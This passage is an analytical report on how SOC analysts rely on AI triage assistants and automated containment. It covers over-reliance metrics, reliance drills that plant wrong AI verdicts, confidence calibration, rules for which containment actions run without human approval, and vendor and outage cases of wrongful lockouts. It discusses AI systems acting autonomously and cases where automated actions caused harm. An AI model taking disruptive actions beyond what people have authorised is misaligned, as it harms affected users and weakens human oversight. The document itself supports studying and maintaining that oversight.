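Most of these experiments tested members of the public on an unfamiliar task. An analyst's first verdict should be more reliable than theirs, especially if the analyst knows the network. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* describes earlier work by Ben-Asher and Gonzalez, in which knowledge of the specific network improved decisions more than general expertise did. A new employee at a managed provider may have little of that knowledge and so gain less from judging an alert alone.

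Singh and colleagues warn in the ContextBuddy paper that delaying recommendations can lead to under-reliance, particularly among experts who already distrust AI. A SOC that asks analysts for a verdict before showing the AI's recommendation should therefore count how often they keep a wrong verdict after seeing a correct recommendation.

The AI in these studies was also wrong far more often than most SOC tools would be. It erred 40% of the time in the alien puzzles, if inferior medicines count as errors, and 50% in the hotel reviews. People who see that many mistakes have a reason to stay alert, but an analyst whose assistant is wrong once in 50 alerts may stop checking its recommendations. Because attacks are rare, a real one is also harder to notice. Over-reliance under pressure could therefore be worse in a SOC than in any of these experiments.

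The sessions were also short. Nobody worked an eight-hour shift, so the results can't show whether asking analysts for a first verdict still works when they are tired. By the end of a night shift, they might just click "harmless" to reveal the AI's answer.

Most of the experiments scored all mistakes about equally, but a missed intrusion can cost a company thousands of times as much as a needless escalation. Higher stakes may not make people more careful in a useful way. In one of Haduong and Smith's conditions, people lost $0.80 for each wrong answer, and those who read ChatGPT's explanations became slightly worse at telling good advice from bad.

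### Choosing alerts for a first judgement

Taken together, the experiments favour showing advice first on most alerts when the queue is long, and asking for a first judgement where wrong advice is both likely and expensive. A first judgement is worth the time if

*chance the AI is wrong × share of wrong answers it stops people accepting × cost of accepting one > extra time.*

Suppose an analyst receives 60 alerts in an eight-hour shift and needs six minutes for each when the recommendation appears first. In the larger alien experiment, having participants answer before seeing the recommendation took about a third longer under time pressure, which would add two minutes per alert here. It also lowered over-reliance by 15 percentage points. The other figures in the table are invented, and the table measures an error by the hours of later work it causes.

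| Kind of alert | Number | Chance AI is wrong | Cost of accepting an error | Saving per alert | Show first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, AI confident | 44 | 2% | 2 hours | 0.4 minutes | AI's answer |
| AI unsure, ordinary account | 8 | 20% | 1 hour | 1.8 minutes | AI's answer |
| AI unsure, administrator or key server | 6 | 20% | 10 hours | 18 minutes | Evidence only |
| Damage apparently under way | 2 | 10% | 10 hours | 9 minutes | AI's answer |

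The analyst makes a first judgement on six alerts, which adds 12 minutes to the shift. By the single-analyst queue formula used earlier, this raises the mean time from an alert's arrival to its completion from 24 minutes to about 28. Asking for a first judgement on all 60 alerts would fill the eight hours, and the queue would grow without limit.

The two alerts about damage under way pass the test but are still exceptions, because the rule counts only the analyst's time. If half of these alerts are real, an intruder reaches another machine every minute, and each machine takes an hour to clean, then a two-minute delay adds an hour of work on average, far more than the nine minutes saved.

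On the six chosen alerts, the analyst should see the evidence, record a verdict after perhaps three minutes, and then open the AI's answer. That leaves about five minutes to compare the two. The AI can run while the analyst reviews the evidence. The screen should also explain why the answer is hidden, because extra time helped in the student experiment only when people knew that the AI's answer was uncertain.

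The software can choose these alerts by their type, the account or machine involved, and the AI's confidence, but it should not use the AI's verdict. If it hid only "harmless" verdicts, analysts would soon learn that a hidden verdict meant "harmless".

The 15-point reduction is the least certain number in the calculation. Based on the published standard errors, the true figure for the alien puzzles could be anywhere from about 2 to 28 points. At either extreme, the six sensitive alerts would still justify a first judgement and the 44 familiar ones would not. The decision would change only for the eight doubtful alerts on ordinary accounts, so a SOC that plants errors in its AI's output to measure its own reduction would learn most by planting them in the recommendations for those alerts.

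## Detecting over-reliance and unjustified distrust

When a SOC plants a wrong verdict in its AI's output and an analyst accepts it, the AI may not have caused the mistake, because some analysts would have made it alone. Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, therefore call people over-reliant only if they follow AI advice on a problem they would solve better without it. A SOC can apply that definition only if it knows how well its analysts do on similar alerts without the AI.

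### Comparing analysts with and without the AI

Two differences capture most of what a SOC needs to know:

*over-reliance = share of wrong AI verdicts that analysts accept − share of the same cases that unaided analysts get wrong*

*under-reliance = share of correct AI verdicts that analysts reject − share of the same cases that unaided analysts get wrong*

In the Microsoft phishing trial, over-reliance on the AI's wrong clearances was 29 percentage points (46% − 17%). Analysts accepted more of its wrong "malicious" verdicts, but over-reliance on those was only 6 points (54% − 48%), which could easily be chance. Someone looking only at acceptance rates would have wrongly concluded that over-reliance was greater for the "malicious" verdicts.

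Under-reliance is normally negative, because correct advice should reduce mistakes. For correct clearances in the trial, the analysts' error rate was 14% with the AI and 35% without it, so under-reliance was −21 points. Accepting every correct clearance would have given −35, so the analysts got about 60% of the possible benefit. Zero would mean they did no better than without the AI. A positive value would mean correct advice made them worse, perhaps because they rejected answers that they knew came from a machine.

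A SOC can get its own baseline by hiding the AI's output on a random sample of alerts. The sample has to be random because analysts would probably choose alerts they find easy, which would make the baseline look too good.

### Why agreement rates mislead

The share of AI verdicts that analysts accept is relatively easy to collect, but it doesn't show whether they accepted the right ones. If the AI is right about 90 of 100 alerts, an analyst who agrees with it 90 times may have rejected all 10 of its errors or accepted all 10.

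| Analyst | Correct verdicts accepted | Wrong verdicts accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects only the wrong verdicts | 90 | 0 | 100 |
| Rejects one verdict in ten at random | 81 | 9 | 82 |
| Rejects only correct verdicts | 80 | 10 | 80 |

The range of possible decision accuracy widens as the AI gets worse. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right two-thirds of the time and people who follow it two-thirds of the time. Their decisions could be anywhere from 33% to 100% correct.

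An analyst who agrees with every AI verdict may have checked each one and found nothing wrong, so even complete agreement doesn't prove that the analyst accepted the verdicts unchecked. People can also reach the same answer as an AI without seeing its verdict. Going by the published percentages for the phishing trial, analysts who saw the AI's verdicts matched them on about 83% of emails and controls who didn't see them matched on about 65%, so most of the agreement would have happened anyway.

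Asking analysts how much they trust the AI isn't enough to detect over-reliance or unjustified distrust. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments that measured reliance through behaviour, Raees and Papangelis (2026) warn that people can express high trust in a system simply because it agrees with them.

### Recording a first answer

In 20 of those 22 experiments, people answered before seeing the AI's advice and could then change their answer. Changing a right answer to a wrong one after bad advice is over-reliance, and keeping a wrong answer despite good advice is under-reliance. This method tracks each decision before and after the advice, so it doesn't need a separate control group.

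Detecting over-reliance or unjustified distrust takes a lot of alerts. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that reliance can't be inferred when an analyst's first answer agrees with the AI's advice. If an analyst and an AI are each right 90% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, they disagree on only 18% of yes-or-no verdicts.

Averages can also hide the situations in which teams misjudge AI advice far more often. In an experiment reported in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answered questions with help from AI systems. Bad advice misled them in only 1.7% of the cases where they had started out right (over-reliance), and they missed 3.9% of their opportunities to benefit from the AI (under-reliance). But under-reliance rose to 64.5% when one AI agreed with a team's wrong answer, and over-reliance passed 10% when the AIs agreed on a wrong answer. Two assistants built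 on the same model are likely to share some mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than a SOC might assume.

Asking analysts for their own answer before they see the AI's also changes the behaviour this method is meant to measure. In the alien-medicine experiment, it lowered over-reliance under time pressure by 15 points. A SOC that normally shows the AI's verdict first would therefore underestimate over-reliance with this method, and would learn more by hiding the AI's verdict on random alerts.

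### Security experiments with students and researchers

In *Bridging Expertise Gaps*, Tariq, Singh and colleagues (2025) studied 34 people judging emails and 24 judging records of network traffic. None of the traffic group worked as a security analyst, though all had a background in computer science. Each person judged three emails or two traffic samples alone, and the same number with a language model they could question.

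| | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing emails, precision | 60% | 73% | 77% |
| Phishing emails, recall | 100% | 91% | 94% |
| Network intrusions, precision | 100% | 73% | 78% |
| Network intrusions, recall | 50% | 59% | 75% |

People with AI did better than people alone on every measure. In the traffic task, they also found more intrusions than people or the AI did alone, which suggests they didn't simply copy the AI's answers. However, everyone in that task worked alone first, so practice may explain some of the gain. The whole study used six emails and four traffic samples, and the models (Llama 2 for emails and GPT-4 for traffic) are now old.

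The researchers also counted how people responded when they and the AI disagreed.

| Response to the AI | Emails | Traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected a mistake after good advice | 14 | 14 |
| Kept a mistake despite good advice | 8 | 6 |
| Dropped a correct answer after bad advice | 3 | 5 |

When the person was wrong and the AI was right, people took its advice 64% of the time on emails and 70% on traffic. The last row looks reassuring only because the AI was seldom wrong. In the traffic task, 13% of its answers were wrong, or about six if each of the 48 judgements counts once. Five people dropping a correct answer would then mean that participants followed almost all of the AI's wrong answers.

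Similar shares of the two groups reported high or complete trust in the AI, about 58% in the email group and 55% in the traffic group. Yet bad advice led to errors in about 3% of judgements in the email task and 10% in the traffic task. With only eight such cases in total, the difference could be due to chance, but a SOC that relied on a trust questionnaire wouldn't have known to look for it.

In the email task, the odds that people followed the AI were nearly five times as high when its wording sounded certain.

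*LLMs in Cybersecurity* (Pekaric, Zech and Mattson, 2025) provides weaker evidence. The researchers ran two focus groups of master's students, 11 without a language model and 10 who could use any model they liked. On one harmless email, 88% of answers were correct in the group with models and 18% in the other. The researchers conclude that the models also worsened automation bias, especially among less resilient people. But they compared the final answers of different students. To measure automation bias, they would have needed to know what advice each student got from a model and what that student would have answered without it.

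The evidence for the link to resilience is also weak. It comes from ten people whose scores on a resilience questionnaire barely differed, with a standard deviation of less than one point on a scale from 6 to 30.

When the students matched defences to threats, all ten with a model paired redundancy (spare systems and copies) with ransomware. Six of the 11 without a model did the same, and the rest chose among three other threats. Pekaric and colleagues write that the model users often misapplied redundancy, but their own percentages show the opposite. The shared answer was a good one here, but a shared mistake would be just as uniform, so a second SOC analyst who consults the same model isn't an independent check on the first.

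### How far the results apply to trained people

Most evidence on reliance comes from people with little at stake. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices. Trained people doing their own work seem to resist bad advice better. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. In all four, experts did tasks from their own field. The other studies with such experts did find bias, but much less of it.

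*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at West Point, the American military academy, with members of the public on an identification task. When the AI was wrong about an easy case, the West Point group had about 60% lower odds of following it, after allowing for factors such as age, trust in AI and performance in practice rounds. The groups may still have differed in other ways, so the result doesn't show that military training caused the lower odds.

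Expertise only partly protects against automation bias, as the analysts in the phishing trial showed. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, concludes from aviation that interfaces contribute to the bias even among highly trained pilots.

### What working analysts report

Jack Tilbury and Stephen Flowerday of the University of Tulsa have written the most about automation bias in security operations centers. For *Automation Bias and Complacency in Security Operation Centers* (2024), they screened 599 articles and reviewed 48. They recommend telling analysts how reliable a tool has been over time and how confident it is in its current recommendation. Analysts need both because a tool with a good record can still have low confidence about a particular alert.

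*The Rationality of Automation Bias in Security Operation Centers* (2024) proposes four success factors for decision aids. A SOC should choose what to automate by task and by process, appraise how well the automation performs, and train analysts to use it. A companion review, *Humans and Automation*, adds that higher levels of automation suit well-defined processes and less severe threats, while analysts should keep control of ambiguous work. These recommendations are sensible but untested. The others depend on the appraisal, since nobody can train analysts to rely on a tool appropriately without knowing where it fails.

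Analysts may not want to work the way these recommendations assume. In *Human-Automation Preferences in Security Operations Centers*, Tilbury and Flowerday (2025) surveyed 720 analysts, who favoured either fully human or fully automated handling, with little desire for anything in between. Checking an AI's recommendation falls between the two. However, the survey recorded preferences, and analysts who dislike checking may still do it well.

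Some analysts avoid the AI altogether. Slavova and Zhauniarovich interviewed 15 analysts, data scientists and managers at a large international financial organisation, where staff had AI tools but made little use of them. The reasons included mistrust, poor feedback mechanisms and fears about job security. Interviews like these can show why people ignore a tool, but not whether ignoring it was a mistake, because that depends on how good the tool was.

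### Distrust after a visible error

One early mistake by an AI tool may make analysts distrust it for a long time. In *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences*, Malamas and Koutras (2026) logged people's decisions as they triaged a series of simulated alerts with an AI, and asked them to explain their reasoning. Some participants gradually accepted more recommendations and decided faster. Others, after misleading advice early on, kept checking and overruling the AI even when it was right. Confident wording increased acceptance in this study too.

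The pattern is plausible, but the study gives little idea of its size. It does not report the number of participants or give figures for the override rates, and not all participants were SOC analysts. Everyone also saw the same alerts in the same order, including the same early errors, so the difference between the two groups must have come partly from the participants themselves, such as whether they noticed the errors. To isolate the effect of an early error, researchers would have to randomly assign some participants to see one.

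Some distrust after an early error is reasonable. Suppose an analyst thinks a new tool is equally likely to be good, with 2% of its verdicts wrong, or bad, with 20% wrong. One error in the first five verdicts makes it about 82% likely that the tool is bad. If the next 20 verdicts are right, the probability falls to about 7%. An analyst who still rechecks everything at that point is too suspicious.

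This assumes the analyst learns that the 20 verdicts were right. A wrong verdict that causes trouble gets attention, but a correct one is usually forgotten once the ticket is closed. Showing analysts the results of recent audits, including the AI's successes, would give them a reason to revise their opinion. After a vendor fixes a known fault, the SOC should show the results since the fix separately, because the old errors no longer reflect how the tool performs.

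### Confidence scores and the cost of mistakes

A confidence score could help analysts decide when to rely on the AI, provided the score is calibrated. With a calibrated score, 90% of the alerts that the AI rates 90% likely to be attacks really are attacks.

Scores that are calibrated in a vendor's test may not be calibrated in a real queue, because calibration depends on the base rate of attacks. If half the alerts in the test are attacks, a score that correctly indicates a 90% chance of an attack there would indicate only about an 8% chance in a queue where 1% of alerts are attacks. A SOC therefore has to check the scores against its own resolved alerts.

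A calibrated score still doesn't tell an analyst what to do, because a missed attack usually costs far more than a false alarm. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, combine the two using a standard rule, which is to escalate when the chance of an attack is at least

*cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed attack).*

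If a missed attack costs ten times as much as a false alarm, an alert should go to a senior analyst when the probability of an attack is above 1 ÷ 11, or 9.1%. An alert that is 90% likely to be harmless is above that threshold, although the figure sounds like a reason to close it. If a missed attack costs 20 times as much, the threshold falls to 4.8%, so an alert that is 95% likely to be harmless should also go to a senior analyst.

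Chowdhury and Tanvir applied three rules to a public dataset of network traffic. The results below are for the simpler of their two detection models, with a loss of ten units for each missed attack and one for each false alarm.

| Escalate when the score is at least | Missed attacks | False alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, uncalibrated | 23,693 | 12,959 | 249,889 |
| 70%, uncalibrated | 32,490 | 9,285 | 334,185 |
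| 9.1%, calibrated | 2,286 | 20,396 | 43,256 |

With the other model, missed attacks fell from 27,400 under the first rule to 77 under the third.

This test had no human participants, only software that followed each rule perfectly. The 70% threshold is the researchers' assumption about how analysts would react to a misleading confidence display. The results show the benefit of a lower threshold when misses are heavily penalized, but not whether showing analysts anything would help them. The researchers also added a safety rule that escalates alerts scored between 45% and 55%, but it could never change a decision because those alerts already exceed the 9.1% escalation threshold. They plan to test the displays themselves with 25 students and 15 practitioners.

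Experiments with people give little reason to expect that a confidence score alone will help much. In Rajhans's alert-triage experiment, decisions were least accurate with a confidence display alone, and 42% of participants said they glanced at the display but rarely inspected the details. Raees and Papangelis list showing the AI's uncertainty among the measures that had no effect on whether people relied on the AI appropriately. A display that turned the score into advice, such as "escalate, because a miss here would be worse than a check", would at least spare a hurried analyst the calculation. Nobody seems to have tested whether analysts would follow such advice.

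### When relying on the AI is sensible

If an AI is right more often than the analyst, overruling it can make decisions worse. In the phishing trial, analysts would have classified 92% of emails correctly by accepting every AI verdict. Those who saw the verdicts classified 83% correctly, and the control group 68%. The published percentages imply that an analyst who saw the verdicts overruled about four of the 25 and was right to do so about once.

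By that measure, the analysts trusted the AI too little, even though they also missed attacks that it had wrongly cleared. The same analysts rejected some good advice and accepted some bad advice.

Counting every mistake equally favours the AI, however. When analysts overruled a clearance, they raised about five false alarms for each attack they caught. This made their results worse under the trial's scoring, which weighted a missed attack as heavily as four false alarms, but would have improved them if a missed attack had counted as ten. Whether overruling the AI is unjustified distrust or sensible caution therefore depends on how much worse a missed attack is than a false alarm for a particular SOC.

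An analyst also has good reason to overrule a generally better AI when they know something it doesn't, as the university analysts did about Cloudflare tunnels. A SOC can look for such cases by calculating how often overrides are right for each type of alert. If overrides are usually right, the AI probably lacks information that the SOC could give it. If they are rarely right and misses do little harm, analysts can accept the AI's verdict and spend their time elsewhere.

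### Skill loss and dependence

Relying on an AI that is usually right may still erode analysts' skills over time. Tilbury and Flowerday warn of this effect, drawing on research on automation in general. The security experiments described here are too short to test it, and nobody seems to have followed SOC analysts for long enough to find out.

Tariq and colleagues suggest that AI can build skills rather than erode them, because people who judged three emails with the model and then three alone kept improving. But scores also rose when people worked alone first, and no group worked without AI throughout, so practice could explain the improvement. In the traffic task, 40% of participants said they had learned a lot, but that was their own opinion after an hour's work. An assistant that explains unfamiliar data may well teach a beginner and still let an expert's skills decline over several years.

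A SOC that already hides the AI's recommendations on some alerts can use the same alerts to detect skill loss. If an analyst becomes less accurate or slower on them over several months, the analyst may be getting out of practice. The SOC has to compare similar alerts, because the remaining alerts are harder on average when automation removes the easy ones.

Dependence is a separate problem that can affect even analysts who have lost no skill. The analyst in the earlier queue example receives five alerts an hour but can close only four by hand, so an eight-hour AI outage would leave eight alerts waiting on average. A team that had reduced its staff because of the AI would fall behind much faster.

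### Warning signs in logs

Reviewers can use logs to find decisions worth re-examining, although logs don't record what the analyst was thinking. Malamas and Koutras found that people who came to depend on the AI decided faster and overruled it less often. An analyst who is getting better at the job, or whose AI has improved, would do the same. The table therefore lists an innocent explanation for each sign and a way to test that explanation.

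| Sign | Innocent explanation | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The analyst accepts verdicts without opening any evidence | The alerts are familiar | Have someone recheck a random sample |
| Decisions get faster and overrides become rarer | The AI has improved | Compare the trend with the AI's error rate in audits |
| The analyst accepts doubtful verdicts as fast as confident ones | The scores carry no information | Check how often the AI is right at each score |
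| The analyst repeats most of the AI's searches | Its reports lack evidence | Count how often a repeated search changes the decision |
| Overrides stay high after a fault is fixed | The analyst knows something the AI doesn't | Count how many overrides prove right |

The first three may indicate over-reliance and the last two distrust. None of them justifies disciplining anyone without the test. Analysts who know managers watch for fast decisions can also open a log entry and ignore it, which would make the figures look better without improving their decisions.

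Sometimes the interface causes over-reliance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions while labelling data. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort. A SOC creates the same imbalance if it requires a written reason for overruling the AI but lets analysts accept its verdict with one click. Requiring a short reason either way would remove the imbalance but slow every decision. A compromise is to require reasons both ways only for alerts where a mistake would do serious harm.

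If the logs suggest over-reliance, investigators can test for it directly by planting errors in the AI's recommendations. Hunter and colleagues call this a reliance drill and compare it to the fake phishing emails that companies send their own staff. They advise against running drills during emergencies and say that investigators must correct any harm the planted errors cause. In a SOC, this means someone must be ready to reopen a real alert as soon as an analyst accepts a planted recommendation to dismiss it.

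Hunter and colleagues warn that drills may also make staff under-reliant on AI, make them anxious about being tricked, or lead them to use AI tools that the organisation doesn't monitor. They recommend a debriefing after each drill. A SOC should also score how analysts respond to the AI's correct verdicts during the same period, because an analyst who rejects everything would catch every planted error but also reject every correct verdict.

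## Choosing which containment actions wait for approval

Containment cuts off an intruder's access, usually by isolating a computer from the network, disabling an account or blocking traffic. Each of these actions also stops legitimate work, so a wrong one does harm as soon as it takes effect, whereas an analyst can later reopen an alert that was wrongly dismissed. A SOC therefore has to decide which containment actions its software can carry out without waiting for approval.

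### Three ways to authorise an action

A SOC can make the software wait for approval, let it act first and have an analyst review the action promptly, or let it act within set limits and only audit the results. The autonomy scale in *A Unified Framework for Human AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* covers these options at Levels 2, 3 and 4. At Level 2, the software might isolate an infected laptop by itself but wait for an analyst before isolating a critical server. At Level 4, it contains attacks and restores systems, and people audit its decisions.

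The paper also proposes a formula for the right amount of autonomy:

*autonomy = 1 − (weighted complexity + weighted risk) × (1 − trust).*

Every quantity in the formula runs from 0 to 1. Trust rises when the software gives clear explanations, has a good record and reports little uncertainty. Full trust cancels the risk, so the formula would then give the software as much freedom over a hospital's main server as over a spare laptop. The formula also leaves out the harm that waiting can cause, which is the main reason to automate containment.

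Microsoft's Defender software automates containment within limits. According to Microsoft's documentation, it isolates computers, disables accounts and blocks addresses during an attack, using detectors that are right at least 99% of the time. Customers can exempt particular machines or accounts, and their security teams can undo any action. iTnews' *Microsoft trials automatic device isolation from network in Defender for Endpoint* reports that isolation applies only to staff workstations and lifts after a fixed period.

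### When to act first

The software should act first if

*chance of a real attack × damage done while waiting > chance of a mistake × cost of wrongful containment.*

Waiting for approval adds only the damage done between when the software could act and when an analyst would approve. The rule leads to opposite decisions in these two invented cases.

| | Laptop | Critical server |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a real attack | 90% | 30% |
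| Damage done while waiting | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Cost of wrongful containment | $5,000 | $50,000 |
| Expected cost of waiting | $9,000 | $3,000 |
| Expected cost of acting first | $500 | $35,000 |
| Better choice | Act first | Ask first |

By the same rule, acting before approval is better if the probability of an attack is above 33% for the laptop or 83% for the server. At 99%, acting first is better unless a mistake does more than 99 times as much harm as the delay.

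A SOC has to estimate the chance of an attack from its own alerts, not from a vendor's test, as with any confidence score. Microsoft tests new detectors in an audit mode before releasing them. A SOC can do something similar by having the software log its intended actions for a few weeks without taking them, then counting how many of those actions analysts would have wanted.

### Reversible actions and unstaffed nights

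The answer for the server changes if someone can undo a mistake quickly, or if nobody is there to approve the action.

| Change to the server case | Expected cost of waiting | Expected cost of acting first | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick release cuts the cost of a mistake to $4,000 | $3,000 | $2,800 | Act first |
| Partial containment prevents 80% of the damage, and a mistake costs $2,000 | $2,400 | $1,400 | Act first |
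| Nobody can approve until morning, so waiting does $150,000 of damage | $45,000 | $35,000 | Act first |
| Nobody can release the server until morning either, so a mistake costs $100,000 | $45,000 | $70,000 | Ask first |

Partial containment blocks some of a server's connections and leaves the rest working. Microsoft offers a version for critical machines to keep essential systems running.

"Automate at night" is too simple a rule, as the last two rows show. When the SOC is empty, waiting for approval does more harm, but mistaken actions can also last longer. An on-call analyst who answers within 15 minutes reduces both problems. For the laptop, the case for acting first is even stronger at night, since its owner is probably asleep.

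A time limit on isolation protects the business when a computer is isolated by mistake and then forgotten. But if nobody has examined the computer before the limit expires, it will reconnect even if an intruder still controls it, so the limit should be longer than the SOC's slowest response.

### Approvals that take seconds

The rule so far assumes that the approving analyst catches every mistake. A more realistic version multiplies the right-hand side by the share of mistakes the analyst would stop. In the original server case, waiting for approval is then worthwhile only if the analyst stops more than about 9% of wrongful isolations.

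That threshold is low for an analyst who investigates. In the Microsoft phishing trial, analysts who could open each email and spent about two minutes on it rejected 46% of wrong "malicious" verdicts. An analyst who approves every request within five seconds stops no mistakes, so the server still goes offline, only later. The delay can be much longer than five seconds because the request has to wait until the analyst sees it, which took 22 minutes in the earlier example of a timed alert.

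An analyst can't recheck the evidence in a few seconds, but may have information the software lacks. *Towards AI-Driven Human-Machine Co-Teaming for Adaptive and Agile Cyber Security Operation Centers* (Albanese, Ou and colleagues, 2026) lists the organisation's business needs, its users and its legal obligations as things that analysts consider and tools often miss. An approval request should therefore include questions about these, such as whether the payroll run on this server has finished, along with the evidence of an attack.

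A SOC can settle much of this in advance by recording which machines can go offline, at what hours, and who must be told. The people responsible for each system make the judgement when they have time to think, so it doesn't delay the response during an attack.

### The CyberAlly wargames

The proposed autonomy levels come with something like a trial of CyberAlly, an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT models for exercises in which one team attacks a simulated shipping port and another defends it. *CyberAlly* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an early version that filtered out harmless alerts and sent defenders a summary, suggested commands and reasons through the chat program Slack. People decided what to do with the suggestions.

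*A Unified Framework* reports on exercises in which analysts checked everything at first, then let the assistant isolate computers and block addresses under supervision. Each exercise had four attackers and ten defenders, and the attacks targeted the port's depth sensors, a conveyor belt for iron ore and an automated train.

| | Before | With CyberAlly |
|---|---|---|
| False positives | 70% | 35% |
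| Investigation time | 3 hours | 1 hour |
| Response time | 8 hours | 90 minutes |
| Tickets created automatically | 10% | 75% |

These are large improvements, and the assistant may well have helped, but we can't tell how much because the paper describes no matched team that faced the same attacks without it. Defenders also get faster as they learn a network, and some attacks are easier to contain than others. The assistant's training used two years of simulated incidents and data from the same series of exercises, so it may have been better suited to the port than a newly installed tool would be to a company.

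The wargames show that such an assistant can work with a SOC's other tools, and that analysts can notice and reverse at least some of its unintended blocks. They can't show how much harm a wrong block would do, because no real shipping depended on the systems. Ndichu and colleagues also rank simulations below studies of working SOCs as evidence. In the train scenario, the assistant isolated the controllers for the train's speed and unloading. Doing that by mistake in a real port could stop deliveries, so the decision is much more like the server case than the laptop case.

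### Attacks that automatic containment interrupted

Vendors report most of the documented successes. Microsoft (2026) describes a ransomware attack on an educational institution with more than 2,000 devices, where the intruder already controlled an administrator's account. On the second day, Defender contained five stolen accounts. The intruder had others, and on the fifth day used them to deploy a network-wide policy that switched off security protections.

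Defender responded by pausing new policies on 700 devices. About ten minutes later, the intruder tried to distribute ransomware through another policy, but it reached none of those devices. The intruder did encrypt some machines through file sharing, but about 97% of the targeted devices were not encrypted.

An analyst who approved the pause within ten minutes might also have blocked the ransomware policy, but more devices would have lost their protections by then. Pausing without waiting for approval was an easy choice here because a mistaken pause would only have delayed an administrator's update.

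Containing the five accounts gave the institution three more days but didn't remove the intruder. Similarly, in an earlier case from Microsoft (2025), Defender contained one account during an attack on a manufacturer, but the intruder then obtained an administrator's account, possibly through machines the software didn't cover. Automatic containment therefore gives analysts more time, but they still have to remove the intruder.

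Microsoft also describes a faster case at QNET, a direct-selling company. Defender isolated a laptop 128 seconds after the first serious alert. It took 102 of those seconds to connect the alerts and choose an action, and 26 to carry it out. But the malicious file had been running before the alert, possibly for most of an hour. Nothing more happened on the laptop after isolation, but we can't tell from this case how much damage would have occurred if an analyst had delayed the isolation by five minutes.

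Microsoft sells Defender and chose which cases to publish, so they show that automatic containment can stop attacks but not how often it does.

### Mistakes that affected many users at once

In April 2025, a new Microsoft tool that searches for leaked passwords wrongly locked people out of their accounts at many organisations, according to TechRadar's *A Microsoft Entra security update is locking users out of their accounts*. Petri's *Microsoft Entra ID MACE Credential Revocation Tool Triggers Mass Account Lockouts* reports that Microsoft blamed an internal logging error. In Office 365 for IT Pros' *An Account Blocked by MACE Credential Revocation* (2025), an administrator who lost access on a Saturday morning suspected a false alarm but still recommended a new password as the easiest way to unblock the account. That fix is quick for one person but takes a help desk much longer when hundreds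 of people call.

Undoing an action doesn't always undo its effects. On 19 May 2026, Google Cloud wrongly suspended the account of Railway, which hosts other companies' software (Khanduri and De Arkland, 2026, *Incident Report*). Google lifted the suspension within nine minutes of the first problems, according to TechRadar, but daily.dev's summary of the report gives the length of the outage as about eight hours. Recovery took that long because Railway had to restore disks, computers and network connections separately. One customer made an emergency move to another provider. Google gave no public explanation (InfoQ, 2026), so the suspension may not have been a security response. It still shows why estimates of the harm from wrongful containment should include recovery as well as the time taken to reverse the action.

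Separate tools can also repeat the same mistake. Mechdyne, an IT company, describes a New Year's Day when a Microsoft update labelled a legitimate management program as a threat. Another vendor's security tool responded to the update by quarantining the program and disconnecting devices from the network. Requiring two tools to agree before acting might not have protected a SOC from this error.

The decision rule treats each action separately, so it can't detect when a faulty update has triggered many wrong actions. Limiting the number of automatic actions per hour would help, but ransomware spreading through a network also triggers many actions at once, and stopping then would let it keep spreading. When the software reaches the limit, it should call a person immediately and report whether all the actions came from the same detection rule. If they did, and that rule changed an hour ago, a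 faulty update is a much more likely cause.

Even correct containment can cause trouble if analysts don't recognise it. CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026) recounts a 2025 incident in which an employee entered a password on a fake website. Defender disabled the account and restricted logins on several devices. Analysts mistook the restrictions for a spreading attack and called in the organisation's security leaders. Microsoft's documentation says Defender marks such incidents with a tag and a yellow banner, but analysts have to know what these mean.

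### The dispute over human approval

Robert Enderle, a consultant quoted by CSO Online, considers human response times "effectively obsolete" because malware may be encrypting files before an analyst sees a warning. Johannes Ullrich, dean of research at the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, thinks automatic containment matters most for short-staffed teams but needs careful tuning. Otherwise, attackers can slow the response by getting administrators' accounts disabled. In a laboratory test, a SANS student found that simulated attack activity could cause automatic containment to lock everyone out of a small network.

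Enderle's argument is strong when encryption is already under way, but weaker for an intrusion that lasts five days, because analysts then have time to investigate before most decisions. Ullrich's concern is strongest for actions that affect many people or the administrators who would have to repair the damage. Wrongly isolating one laptop rarely does as much harm as a ransomware attack, but locking out a whole company might.

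Exempting every administrator from automatic containment would be a poor solution, since these are the accounts intruders most want. It would be safer to exempt one emergency account that nobody uses for daily work, and to alert the SOC whenever anyone logs in to it. A SOC could start with rules like these and adjust them to its own costs:

| Proposed action | Rule |
|---|---|
| Isolate one staff laptop | Act first, then review within minutes |
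| Disable one ordinary account | Act first, then phone the user |
| Block an outside address | Act first, unless important services share the address |
| Disable an administrator's account | Act first if another administrator can still log in |
| Isolate a critical server | Limit its connections first, and ask before full isolation |
| Repeat an action across many machines | Act up to a limit, then call the on-call analyst |

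## Testing an AI assistant and judging claims about speed

Those rules depend on how often a SOC's own analysts catch the AI's mistakes. A vendor's figure for time saved doesn't include this, but a SOC can measure both the time saved and the share of mistakes caught in the same test.

### Setting up the test

The test needs alerts whose right answers are known, so past alerts are the obvious source. Someone should recheck them first, because some were closed incorrectly. None should come from the period used to set up the assistant, because the assistant may already have been given those answers. Analysts should see the evidence as it stood when the alert fired. A reputation service may now list an address that was unknown then, which would make the attack much easier to spot.

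A test should assign AI help at random rather than let analysts choose which alerts get it. A large provider can randomly assign analysts to work with or without the AI. In a team of a dozen, a few unusually good analysts could skew the result, so it is better for each person to handle some alerts with the AI and some without, in random order.

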